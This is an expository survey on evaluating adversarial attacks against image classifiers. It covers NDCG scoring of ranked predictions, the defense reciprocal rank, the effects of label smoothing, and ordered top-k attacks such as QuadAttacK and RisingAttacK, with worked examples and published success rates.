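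Ordinary networks also differ in their logits. The 2019 paper found very different logit distributions for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and differences between classes within each network. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports that the best value of T was 5 for ResNet-50 and 10 for DenseNet-121, while VGG-16 did better with a different kind of scaling.

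Even within one network, the top logit doesn't describe the other classes. These logits are invented, and any other classes are assumed to be far below:

| New label | Another wrong class | Old label | Confidence | Old label's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20.4 | 20 | 5 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 400.4 | 400 | 5 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 100 | 60 | 5 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 5 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 3,900 | 1.00 | 2 |

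The last two rows have the same confidence and the same top logit, but in the last row the old label's logit has risen almost as far as the new one's. Something similar can happen in practice, since Weng and colleagues found that the logit loss substantially raises the logits of other classes as well as the target's. A high top logit therefore partly reflects a general rise in logits.

Neither the top logit nor the margin reflects which class the new label is. Mopuri and colleagues show a photograph of a mixing bowl that GoogLeNet labels "eggnog" after one attack and "viaduct" after another. Eggnog is usually served in a bowl, so the first error is much milder, but the two labels could have the same logit.

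### Unconfident outputs

A strong attack can also leave the classifier with almost no confidence in any class. One attack on Brama and colleagues' toy poodle image made "snowmobile" the top class with a probability of only 0.005. The combined probability of the two leading poodle classes fell from about 99% to at most 1%, so the total variation from the clean output was at least 0.98.

The table compares this output with three invented ones for the same photograph.

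| Attacked output | Confidence | Old label's probability | Total variation from clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near tie between toy and miniature poodle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Confident "miniature poodle" | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Two unrelated classes raised together | 0.60 | about 0 | about 0.99 |
| Flat output with "snowmobile" first | 0.005 | at most 0.005 | at least 0.98 |

The most confident error ranks only third by how much the whole output changed, and the least confident error ranks near the top. Low confidence can mean that the attack stopped at the nearest boundary, raised several unrelated classes together, or spread the probability over hundreds of classes. The old label's probability helps to tell these cases apart, since it stays high only when the attack stopped at the boundary. It can't distinguish a confident swap between two poodle classes from a move to unrelated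 classes. That requires comparing the rest of the output with the clean output.

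## Scoring the whole ranked list of predictions

Comparing the whole attacked output with the clean one requires a score that covers every leading class but gives little weight to reordering far down the list. Brama and colleagues borrowed a score for comparing ranked lists from search-engine research. They treat the clean list as correct and score the attacked list from 0 to 1 by how well it reproduces the clean one, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

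### How search engines are scored

The borrowed measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). To use it on a search engine, people first grade each web page for its relevance to a query, say from 0 to 3. The formula turns each grade into a gain, divides the gain by a number that grows with the page's position, and adds up the results for the first k positions:

DCGₖ = Σ (2^relⱼ − 1) / log₂(1 + j), for j = 1 to k

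Here relⱼ is the grade of the page in position j. Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible order gives NDCG at rank k, which is 1 for a perfect list.

Suppose three pages have grades of 3, 2 and 0, so their gains are 7, 3 and 0. In the ideal order, the sum is 7 + 3/1.585, or 8.89. If the search engine swaps the first two pages, the sum is 3 + 7/1.585, or 7.42, and the score is 0.83. If it lists them in reverse, the score is 0.61. (The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels in the division.)

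The logarithm makes the early positions matter most. An item in first place counts in full, one in second place counts for 63%, one in tenth place for 29% and one in 1,000th place for 10%. Moving a class from second place to tenth therefore reduces its weight about 25 times as much as moving it from 400th to 900th.

### From web pages to classes

Nobody has graded all 1,000 ImageNet classes for their relevance to each photograph, so Brama and colleagues base each class's relevance on the classifier's logit for that class on the clean image. The attacked output determines only the new order. If an attack moves the top class to third place, its relevance stays the same, but the formula divides its gain by log₂ 4 instead of log₂ 2.

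The measure also needs a rule for where each list ends, because the discount shrinks so slowly that a bad ranking can score well on a long list. If half of 1,000 classes were equally relevant and the rest irrelevant, a random order would still score about 0.87 on average. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that standard NDCG approaches 1 for any ranking method as the number of items grows. NDCG can still distinguish ranking methods, according to the same paper, but the differences may be small on a long list.

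The first version of the measure appeared in *Heat and Blur*, where Brama and Grinshpoun cut each list by cumulative probability, keeping the longest run of leading classes whose probabilities added up to no more than 0.99. Read literally, that rule leaves the clean list empty whenever the top class alone has a probability above 0.99, and computing the score then means dividing by zero. In the toy poodle photograph, the two leading poodle classes have a combined probability of about 0.99, so a difference in the third decimal place could decide whether the miniature poodle is kept.

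The 2022 version applies a threshold to each class separately. A class stays on the clean list if its softmax probability is at least 0.01, and on the attacked list if it is at least 0.001. A class that falls below the clean threshold has a relevance of zero.

Both papers print a formula that divides each listed class's logit by the sum of the logits. For the two poodles, this gives relevances of 0.506 and 0.494. The worked example in the 2022 paper has 0.505 and 0.495 because it first rescales the logits to between 0 and 1.

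Rescaling matters more than this small difference suggests. If the two highest logits were −1 and −2, the printed formula would give them relevances of 0.33 and 0.67, so the lower-ranked class would count as more relevant. Adding a constant to every logit would also change the relevances, even though the probabilities would stay the same. Rescaling removes both problems, but it makes every relevance depend on the lowest of the 1,000 logits.

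### The toy poodle, recomputed

Only two classes reach 0.01 for the clean photograph. Toy poodle has a relevance of 0.505, which gives a gain of 2^0.505 − 1 = 0.419. Miniature poodle has a relevance of 0.495, which gives a gain of 0.409. The ideal sum is therefore 0.419 at rank 1 and 0.419 + 0.409/1.585 = 0.677 from rank 2 onwards.

FGSM swaps the two poodles. The score is 0.409/0.419, or 0.977, at rank 1 and rises to 0.995 at rank 2, where the toy poodle appears. The targeted CW attack puts "snowmobile" first, which has no relevance to the clean image, so the score at rank 1 is 0. It rises to 0.433 by rank 11. If both poodles are in the first 11 places, that score is possible only with the miniature poodle fourth and the toy poodle eleventh.

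| Places counted | Clean | FGSM | Targeted CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.977 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.260 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.433 |

The two attacks' NDCG scores are at opposite ends of the scale at rank 1, and the rest of the curve shows how far the original classes moved down the list.

The exponential in the gain has little effect here because relevance lies between 0 and 1, where the curve 2^rel − 1 is almost a straight line. Replacing the gain with the relevance itself would change FGSM's first score only from 0.977 to 0.980. In the search example, where the grades were larger, the exponential made a grade of 3 worth more than twice as much as a grade of 2.

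### Adding confidence back

NDCG depends on the attacked probabilities only through the 0.001 cutoff. An output that leaves the two poodles nearly tied gets the same score as one that gives "miniature poodle" 97% and toy poodle 2%. Brama and colleagues' second measure, the defense reciprocal rank, does distinguish between them. It is designed for judging whether a defense has brought back the correct label, but it works just as well on an attacked image:

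(P + 1) / (R + 1)

R is the correct class's rank and P is its probability. Search-engine researchers often use the reciprocal rank, 1/R, and this version adjusts it for confidence.

The adjustment can never outweigh a difference in rank. A class in place R can't have a probability above 1/R, because at least R − 1 other classes have probabilities as high as its own and the total is 1. Putting P = 1/R into the formula gives a score of 1/R. As P approaches 0, the score approaches 1/(R + 1), which is the most that a class in the next place down could get. So first place always scores above 1/2, second place scores between 1/3 and 1/2, third place between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on.

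FGSM scores 0.476 on the toy poodle, which implies that the classifier ranked the correct class second with a probability of about 0.43. The clean image scores only 0.81, because the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.62. An attack that left the toy poodle second with a probability of 0.02 would score 0.34. The targeted CW attack moves the correct class to eleventh place, so it scores about 0.08 whatever the exact probability.

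This score tracks only one class, so like the old label's rank, it doesn't show which other class ranks first. An output with "snowmobile" first at 0.50 and toy poodle second at 0.44 would score 0.48, almost the same as FGSM's swap between poodles. NDCG at rank 1 would be 0 for the snowmobile and 0.977 for the swap, so the two measures are more useful together than alone.

### Five attacks on VGG-19

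Brama and Grinshpoun first tried NDCG in 2020 on VGG-19, using correctly classified images and successful attacks. The attacks were targeted and untargeted CW, targeted L-BFGS and the untargeted boundary attack. Each had between 500 and 800 pairs of clean and attacked images, except the boundary attack, which had 175. At rank 1, the average score was close to 0 for the targeted attacks and about 0.5 for the untargeted ones. From rank 1 to rank 5, the untargeted scores rose sharply, while the targeted scores rose slowly and stayed well below 1.

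In the 2022 experiment, which added FGSM, the averages for the three untargeted attacks (FGSM, boundary and CW) leveled off near 0.7. The two targeted attacks, L-BFGS and CW, lowered the scores throughout the list.

Top-1 accuracy was zero for all five attacks, so it could not show which were stronger. Top-5 accuracy is more informative because a strong attack often pushes the correct class out of the top five, as targeted CW did with the toy poodle. But a weak attack that only swaps the top two classes leaves the correct class in the top five, so the image still counts as correctly classified, just as it would with no attack.

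The plateau of 0.7 is hard to interpret because the highest score a successful attack can get depends on the clean list. If the clean list contains one class, with a relevance of 1, the mildest possible attack moves that class to second place, and the score is at most 1/log₂ 3, or 0.63. If the clean list contains two nearly equal classes, as for the toy poodle, the same swap scores 0.995. A set of images with four fifths of the first kind and one fifth of the second would average 0.70 even if every attack only swapped the top two classes. An average of 0.7 may therefore be close to the highest score a successful attack could get on such a set, and it doesn't mean that the attack disturbed 30% of the list.

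Targeted attacks scored low at rank 1 in the 2020 experiment because their targets were random classes. If the clean list has two classes, a random wrong class has a one in 999 chance of being the other one. A targeted attack that reaches its target will therefore almost always score 0 at rank 1, whichever algorithm is used. The lower ranks are more informative, because the target doesn't directly determine where the original classes end up.

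One version of CW is a strong attack and the other is weak, so the goal matters even when the algorithm is the same. But comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the goal from that of the size of the change to the image, since random targets also need larger changes.

The experiment also doesn't show that untargeted attacks are weak in general, because it didn't include PGD. In Ganeshan and colleagues' tests, the untargeted PGD-ML pushed the correct class to an average rank of 346 at the smaller budget. A class at that rank contributes only 12% of its gain to the score, or nothing if the list is cut off earlier, so the attack would probably have counted as strong under NDCG.

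### Almost all or nothing in first place

Relevance falls very little within the clean list because logits compress the differences between classes. If a third class had just reached the threshold probability of 0.01 for the toy poodle photograph, the top class would be 62 times as probable, but its logit would be only about 4 higher on a scale that spans roughly 25. An attack that put this third class first would score about 0.8 at rank 1. If the class's probability were 0.009 instead, it would have no relevance, and the same attack would score 0.

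So at rank 1 an image usually scores either close to 1 or exactly 0. The 2020 average of about 0.5 for untargeted attacks probably means that the new label was on the clean list for a little over half the images, not that a typical image scored about 0.5.

The zeros are a particular problem when only one class passes the threshold, which must happen whenever the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.99. NDCG then can't distinguish a change to a similar class from a change to an unrelated one. An attack that moves "toy poodle" from first to second place scores 0 at rank 1 and 0.63 at rank 2, whether the new top class is "miniature poodle" or "snowmobile".

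The number of classes that pass also depends on the network's general level of confidence, which researchers can change without changing its rankings. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that an Inception-v4 network trained on ImageNet was overconfident. Dividing its logits by 1.4 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.071 to 0.022.

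For example, an image might have probabilities of 0.992 and 0.008 for its top two classes, with all other classes far below. Only the top class is on the clean list. Dividing the logits by 1.4 changes the two probabilities to about 0.97 and 0.03, which puts both classes on the list. If the original logits span 25, the score of an attack that puts the runner-up first rises from 0 to about 0.78, even though the attack and the order of the classes are the same in both calculations.

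A graded relevance with no cutoff near the top would avoid the jump. Softmax probabilities would provide this, but they can give plausible lower-ranked classes too little relevance. For the toy poodle, a third class at 0.01 would have a sixtieth of the top class's relevance, so a move to a plausible third choice would score almost as badly as a move to a snowmobile. Any choice between these two extremes requires deciding how much a moderately likely class should count, and neither paper tests how sensitive its results are to that decision.

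### A flat output, or rescaled logits?

Some of the printed figures for targeted CW on the toy poodle don't look like softmax probabilities. The leading classes have 0.005 each, and 613 classes have at least 0.001. Softmax would give these values only if all 613 logits were within about 1.7 of the highest one. In the clean output, the third class's logit was 6 below the first's, and CW's loss has no term that favors evening out the logits of the classes ranked below the target.

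Linearly scaled logits would look just like this. If we subtract the lowest of the 1,000 logits from each one and divide the results by their sum, the average value is exactly 0.001, so 613 classes above average would be unremarkable. The top value fits too. If the logits ran from −5 to 20 with a mean of 0, the highest class would get 25/5,000, or 0.005. The clean photograph's highest logit was 20.3, and its relevances imply that its lowest was around −5. Brama and colleagues also write that their results use linearly normalized logits.

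This interpretation is based on the printed figures, and the paper doesn't confirm it or rule it out. But FGSM's reciprocal score implies a probability of 0.43 for the second class, which can only have come from softmax. If the interpretation is right, the example uses softmax for FGSM and scaled logits for the other attack.

If so, the network may have been quite confident in "snowmobile", and we can't rely on the total variation of at least 0.98, which assumes the printed values are probabilities. The order of the classes would stay the same, because linear scaling preserves order just as softmax does.

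However, the lists' lengths would not be comparable. A cutoff of 0.001 on scaled logits keeps every class with an above-average logit, usually hundreds of classes. The same cutoff on softmax probabilities can keep very few. If the top logit is at least 6.9 above all the others, no other class reaches 0.001, and the attacked list contains only the new label.

An attack might change "toy poodle" to "miniature poodle" with a lead of 10. With a softmax cutoff, the toy poodle drops off the attacked list and the score stays at 0.60 from rank 2 onwards. With scaled logits, the toy poodle is still in second place and the score is 0.995. For an image with one class on its clean list, the corresponding scores are 0 and 0.63. Reproducing the 2022 curves therefore requires knowing which scale the cutoff used, especially for attacks with a large margin.

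### Newcomers and missing originals

NDCG gives credit only for clean classes that stay near the top. For the toy poodle photograph, cocker spaniel and snowmobile count as equally irrelevant because neither reaches 0.01 in the clean output. An attack that replaces both poodle classes with spaniels and terriers therefore scores the same as one that replaces them with vehicles.

However, NDCG works on the harvester photograph, where every rule based on categories failed. If the classifier gave "hay" at least 1% for the clean image, an attack that puts "hay" first gets a high score and counts as weak. This is possible because the list comes from the individual image, so it can include everything the classifier recognized there.

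The drawback is that scoring an attack this way requires the clean image, whereas the defense reciprocal rank requires only the correct label. Researchers who made the attacked image from a photograph have the original, but a company that receives a suspicious upload doesn't, and an image that an attacker generated from a written description may have no original.

Each network is also scored against its own ideal list, so a score of 0.7 on one network and 0.5 on another doesn't show that the second was damaged more. The lower score may come from shorter clean lists.

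### Is the clean ranking a good standard?

Using the clean list as the right answer assumes that the order of its lower places is meaningful. Training gives little direct reason to expect this, because the usual labels set a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, so they don't indicate which wrong class should rank second.

The best-known argument that the lower-ranked predictions are meaningful comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They point out that a network might give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but still one many times greater than its probability of being a carrot. They argue that these ratios show how the network generalizes.

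Their evidence comes from distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. On MNIST, the large network made 67 errors on the test set and a small one trained normally made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's output probabilities, it made 74. They divided the logits by a temperature of 20 before applying softmax so that the wrong classes would count for more.

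In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train the small network to copy the large one. The small network could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. After they corrected one number, the small network's overall bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The large network's outputs for wrong classes evidently contained a lot of information about what a 3 looks like.

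Much of that information is in probabilities too small to count toward NDCG. In Hinton and colleagues' illustration, one handwritten 2 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 has these probabilities reversed. Both numbers are far below the 0.01 cutoff, so both images would have a clean list containing only "2".

Ignoring the bottom of the list may also be justified. Hinton and colleagues note that training hardly constrains very negative logits, so these could be very noisy. When their small network had only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which give more weight to those logits. They think this strongly suggests that leaving those logits out can help a network too small to learn everything. This result supports using a cutoff, but not any particular value.

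Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) checked this more directly for ImageNet in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They asked people which of several proposed labels applied to each validation image, then tested whether classifiers' second and third predictions were among the accepted labels. Those predictions were right far less often than the first ones but far more often than chance, and they were more accurate in networks whose first predictions were more accurate. A clean list is therefore a better standard when it comes from a better classifier, and VGG-19 is an old network that is less accurate than newer ones.

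About 29% of the images that Beyer and colleagues relabeled either contained several objects or belonged to a class with a near-duplicate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard. For these images, a high-scoring second prediction is often also correct, so it is reasonable for NDCG to penalize swapping the top two predictions only slightly.

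The new labels could replace the classifier's logits as the source of relevance, which would hold every network to the same standard. But the relabeling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, so at least 77% of the images have only one label. For those images, swapping one poodle breed for another would again score 0 at rank 1.

The clean ranking mostly reflects appearance. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) averages a ResNet-18's outputs over all the images in each CIFAR-10 class. In these averages, animals get some probability of being other animals, but birds and airplanes also resemble each other. If a network gives a bird a 2% chance of being an airplane, then an attack that changes the predicted label to airplane is weak by NDCG, even though the new label belongs to a different category. That is reasonable for measuring how much the attack changed the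 network's output, but less so for measuring harm.

### What label smoothing does to the list

Label smoothing, a common training method, can remove some of the information that the clean list is supposed to contain. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, it changes the correct class's target from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and every other class's target from 0 to α/K. For ImageNet with α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999. A network that matched these targets exactly would give every wrong class the same logit, about 9.1 below the correct one, so the clean list would rank the correct class first and leave the others tied.

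Real networks don't match the targets exactly, but Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing clearly moves them in that direction. They plotted an Inception-v4 network's internal features for images of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. With ordinary training, some poodles were closer to the tench than others. With label smoothing, every poodle was about equally far from the tench. The network's accuracy was 80.9% either way, so you couldn't tell from accuracy which kind of clean list it produces.

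The loss shows up in distillation too. On MNIST, a large network trained with label smoothing made slightly fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but a small network trained to copy the first made more errors than one trained to copy the second (0.91% against 0.74%). Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two logits revealed about which training image the network had been given. Late in training with smoothing, the difference revealed little more than which of the two classes the image belonged to.

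Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, dispute how much this matters. They agree that smoothing erases differences, but find that this harms dissimilar classes, such as poodles and tench, which are easy to tell apart anyway. Smoothing moves similar classes, such as the two poodles, further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. They also averaged a ResNet-50's outputs over the images in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and found that the relations between classes survived smoothing.

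The two findings are compatible because Shen and colleagues' averages describe classes, while Müller and colleagues found that smoothing erases information about individual images. Smoothing can preserve the general resemblance between toy and miniature poodles while removing the information that a particular toy poodle looks more like a miniature than most do. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* makes a similar distinction, attributing the drawback of smoothing to the compression of differences within a class.

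According to *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025), what a network trained with label smoothing has learned transfers less well to other tasks.

NDCG's standard comes from the individual image, so the score depends on the kind of information that label smoothing removes. Smoothing could also change the score for the mildest attacks. If it pushes the two poodle classes far enough apart, the miniature poodle falls below 0.01 in the clean output, and a swap that scored 0.977 at rank 1 would score 0. This probably doesn't affect the published results, since VGG-19 is older than label smoothing, but it would affect a comparison between VGG-19 and many later networks.

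Other training methods try to keep the relations between classes. Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025) object in *Label Smoothing++* that ordinary smoothing treats all wrong classes as equally important. Their version fixes the target for the correct class and lets the network learn how to divide the rest among the wrong classes. So two networks with the same design and similar accuracy could have quite different clean lists, depending on the kind of smoothing used in training.

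Replacing each image's clean list with the average output for its class would make the standard more stable. The average would smooth out accidents of a single photograph, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that it would hold up better under label smoothing. But it would also discard details specific to the image. For example, hay would stay on the list for a harvester only if enough of the other harvester photographs had hay in them.

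## Attacks that set the order of several classes

NDCG measures how much of the clean list remains after an attack, but an attacker can also choose in advance which k classes should top the new list, and in what order. This is an ordered top-k attack, and it succeeds only if those classes take the first k places in exactly that order. *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) introduced the idea. Zhang and Wu exclude the correct class from the chosen k, so a successful attack always moves that class to place k + 1 or lower.

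They wanted this guarantee because ordinary targeted attacks often leave the correct class near the top. When they ran CW with a single target on a ResNet-50, 30 optimization steps per trial pushed the correct class down to an average rank of 20.4. With 1,000 steps, which give the attack time to shrink the change to the image, the correct class fell only to an average rank of 2.6 and stayed in the top five for 87% of the images. Both versions succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. Untargeted PGD pushed the correct class to an average rank of about 307. So the targeted CW attack that looked strong in Brama and colleagues' experiment can leave the correct class in second or third place if it runs long enough.

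### Extending the CW loss

Zhang and Wu's simpler method extends the CW loss to a chosen order t₁, …, t_k:

L = Σ max(0, max{zⱼ : j not in t₁…tᵢ} − min{zⱼ : j in t₁…tᵢ}), for i = 1 to k

Term i compares the lowest logit among the first i chosen classes with the highest logit among all the other classes. It is zero once the first i chosen classes all have higher logits than the others, so the sum is zero only when the chosen classes are in the right order. With k = 1, this is the ordinary CW loss.

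Suppose the attacker wants "snowmobile" first and "cocker spaniel" second for the toy poodle in the four-class example. The snowmobile's logit is 4.82 below the toy poodle's, and the spaniel's is 3.72 below. Both terms equal 4.82 because the snowmobile has the lowest logit in both comparisons. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019), used only the logit of class tᵢ in term i, which would make the second term 3.72. Both versions of the loss reach zero at the same point, but the later one puts more weight on a chosen class that is far behind.

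Like the ordinary CW attack, this one minimizes a weighted sum of the loss and the L2 change. It tries nine weights, so "9 × 30" means nine trials of 30 steps each.

### Adversarial distillation

The other method, adversarial distillation, starts by building a complete output distribution for the attack to match. The first chosen class gets a logit of 10, and each chosen class after it gets 0.3 less than the one before. Every other class gets a logit equal to its average similarity to the chosen classes, plus a tiny constant. Zhang and Wu measure similarity by the cosine between embeddings of the class names from GloVe, a model based on how words occur together in text. Softmax then turns the logits into the target distribution.

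For k = 5, the chosen classes get probabilities of about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%. The other 995 classes together get between 0.5% and 4%, depending on their similarities to the chosen classes. If the attacker chose five vehicles, other vehicles would get a slightly larger share of this remainder than fish would. A class with an average similarity of 0.6 gets about 1.8 times the probability of a class with zero similarity.

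The attack then searches for a small change to the image that brings the classifier's output close to this target distribution. The KL divergence from the attacked output to the target replaces the extended CW loss in the weighted sum.

Zhang and Wu write that their framework allows explicit control over where the correct class ends up, but their formula doesn't treat that class specially. If the chosen classes resemble the correct one, the target distribution puts the correct class just below them. They ran every experiment with the similarity term at the same nonzero strength, so their results can't show how much it helps.

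They tested both methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, with random classes in a random order. The table gives average success rates, with the average L2 change in brackets, measured on pixel values between 0 and 1. AOGNet is another convolutional network.

| k | Steps | ResNet-50: CW | ResNet-50: distillation | DenseNet-121: CW | DenseNet-121: distillation | AOGNet: CW | AOGNet: distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
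| 1 | 9 × 1,000 | 100% (0.52) | 100% (0.47) | 100% (0.53) | 100% (0.49) | 100% (0.48) | 100% (0.40) |
| 2 | 9 × 1,000 | 100% (0.91) | 100% (0.70) | 100% (0.72) | 100% (0.62) | 100% (0.70) | 100% (0.54) |
| 5 | 9 × 30 | 29.3% (7.94) | 80.7% (5.13) | 73.7% (7.65) | 92.7% (3.57) | 10.8% (6.41) | 46.3% (5.28) |
| 5 | 9 × 1,000 | 100% (2.16) | 100% (1.35) | 100% (1.89) | 100% (1.29) | 100% (1.73) | 100% (1.01) |
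| 10 | 9 × 30 | 0% | 0.2% (8.18) | 0% | 0.3% (8.48) | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9 × 100 | 11.8% (7.82) | 51.2% (6.14) | 12.4% (7.83) | 61.4% (7.71) | 12.6% (7.57) | 11.6% (6.56) |
| 10 | 9 × 1,000 | 64.5% (5.99) | 98.4% (3.45) | 97.2% (5.67) | 100% (3.19) | 99.9% (4.93) | 99.8% (3.43) |

With 1,000 steps per trial, distillation needs about seven to nine times as much L2 change to fix ten places as to fix one. Its advantage in success rate is largest with few steps, and on AOGNet it disappears at k = 10. A longer search usually found the order, so a low success rate at large k reflects the search more than the classifier.

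Both methods largely failed at k = 20 and above, even with 1,000 steps. Distillation may have failed partly because its target distribution gives the class in 20th place a probability of only about 0.0009, so putting the last few classes in the wrong order barely changes the KL divergence.

### QuadAttacK

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) points out another weakness of the extended CW loss. Suppose there are five classes, the chosen order for the top three is 2, 3, 1, and the classifier currently ranks all five as 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The chosen classes are already in the right order relative to one another, so the attack only has to move classes 4 and 5 below them. But the loss is 3z₄ − z₁ − z₂ − z₃, which doesn't compare the chosen classes with one another. The next step might therefore produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, with the right three classes on top but in the wrong order.

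QuadAttacK states the order directly as a set of inequalities:

z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄, z₁ > z₅

With 1,000 classes there are 999 inequalities, whatever k is. Because the last layer only adds up weighted features, every inequality is linear in those features. Finding the closest features that satisfy them all is a quadratic programme, a standard problem of minimizing a quadratic function under linear constraints.

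The attack alternates between two steps. First, a solver finds the nearest features that give the chosen order, using inequalities that require each logit to be at least 0.2 above the next. Then a gradient step changes the pixels to move the image's features towards those, while a penalty keeps the change small. One gradient step rarely reaches the features the solver found, so the solver runs again from the new features each time. Rerunning the solver makes each iteration about 13 times slower than a distillation step on ResNet-50, and four times slower on ViT-B, a vision transformer.

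With one trial of 60 steps, QuadAttacK fixed ten random places on ResNet-50 for 99.8% of images, compared with 10.0% for distillation. On DenseNet-121, the rates were 99.6% and 51.1%. At k = 15 and k = 20, the older methods failed completely, while QuadAttacK had these success rates:

| Network | k = 15 | k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 94.0% | 25.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| ViT-B | 70.6% | 59.6% |
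| DeiT-S | 93.1% | 75.0% |

Paniagua, Grainger and Wu note that when the chosen classes are far from the clean predictions, the gaps between them in the attacked output are often small. This happens because the method requires only the right order and a minimum gap. If 20 chosen classes were each exactly 0.2 apart in logits, the top one's confidence would be at most about 0.18.

### Thirty places

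The smallest change in features doesn't necessarily correspond to the smallest change in pixels, so Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) solve the problem directly in pixel space in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. Their attack, RisingAttacK, approximates the logits near the current image as linear functions of the pixels. To keep the calculation manageable, it tracks only the k chosen classes, the 5k highest-scoring other classes and one combined value for the rest. It then finds the directions in pixel space that most affect the order of these logits, changes the image along the best combination of those directions, and repeats the process with a new approximation.

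They gave both attacks 60 steps and the same random lists. The table shows success rates, with the average L2 change for successful images in brackets.

| Network | k | QuadAttacK | RisingAttacK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 98.7% (6.5) | 99.4% (2.1) |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 83.4% (10.1) | 83.1% (3.7) |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 20.8% (11.8) | 66.4% (7.0) |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 99.9% (6.8) | 100% (2.7) |
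| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 83.4% (11.6) | 98.1% (6.0) |
| DenseNet-121 | 30 | 0% | 40.7% (14.7) |
| ViT-B | 10 | 91.3% (4.5) | 99.4% (2.0) |
| ViT-B | 20 | 78.3% (7.9) | 98.6% (3.8) |
| ViT-B | 30 | 32.7% (9.7) | 95.3% (9.7) |
| DeiT-B | 10 | 97.6% (4.4) | 100% (1.5) |
| DeiT-B | 20 | 96.1% (7.7) | 99.6% (2.9) |
| DeiT-B | 30 | 6.4% (9.4) | 51.5% (9.4) |

QuadAttacK's success rate for setting the top 20 places on ResNet-50 is 83.4% here and 25.5% in the 2023 paper, with the same number of steps. The later test used a different trained copy of the network, started from the clean image instead of adding a little noise, and made larger changes to the image. The largest number of places an attack can set clearly depends on details like these.

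The 2025 paper concludes that RisingAttacK is consistently better, but bases this on a combined figure that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. For five places on ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeded on 57.1% of images and QuadAttacK on 99.8%, yet RisingAttacK still scored higher on the combined figure because its successful changes were much smaller. RisingAttacK is also slow at large k, taking 17 to 43 seconds per image for 30 places, compared with three to five for QuadAttacK.

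Setting the order of the top 30 classes takes larger image changes than the usual limits allow. In RisingAttacK's successful attacks, the average L∞ change was between about 13/255 and 27/255, depending on the network. For the top 20 classes, the average stayed below 8/255 on ResNet-50 and DeiT-B.

### What success at order k guarantees

An image that passes the test for ten places also passes it for any smaller number, including one, which is an ordinary targeted attack on the top class, but an image that passes for one place may fail for more. With nine trials of 30 steps on ResNet-50, distillation reached a single target for 99.9% of images and a ten-place order for 0.2%.

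About 10³⁰ ordered lists of ten can be drawn from 999 wrong classes. The researchers chose their lists at random, so the high success rates show that someone with full access to one of these networks can put nearly any such list at the top of the ranking. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu report that QuadAttacK's images don't transfer well to other networks, because the attack fits them to one network's features.

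Other attacks have looser goals for the top-ranked classes. *GSBA^K* (2025) accepts the chosen classes in any order (ten classes have 3.6 million possible orders) and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The normalized cross-entropy loss in *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* pushes the correct class as far down the ranking as possible without specifying what replaces it. Even a looser goal can get harder to meet as k, the number of top classes, grows. In *TkML-AP* (2021), the untargeted top-k attack kFool succeeded on 93.7% of images at the smallest k and 88.7% at the largest.

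### Kendall's tau and pictures with several labels

Ordered top-k success is all or nothing, so an output with nine of ten places right counts as a failure. Kendall's tau gives partial credit. It takes every pair of classes and checks whether two lists put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, and D is the number in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed ones. In the four-class example, attack A swaps one of the six pairs, so its tau with the clean list is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Attack B reverses every pair, so its tau is −1.

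*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on classifiers that can assign several labels to one picture. These classifiers give each label its own probability and count a label as present if that probability is at least 0.5. The attacker chooses which labels to add, which to remove and which to leave unchanged.

The Rank II attack sorts the labels into five levels, from top to bottom: labels to add, present labels to keep, labels the attacker doesn't care about, absent labels to keep absent, and labels to remove. The attack penalizes labels that are out of order, tries several weights for the penalty, and keeps the image whose output has the highest tau with the five levels. Rank I is a simpler version with three levels, with the labels that should be present at the top and those that should be absent at the bottom.

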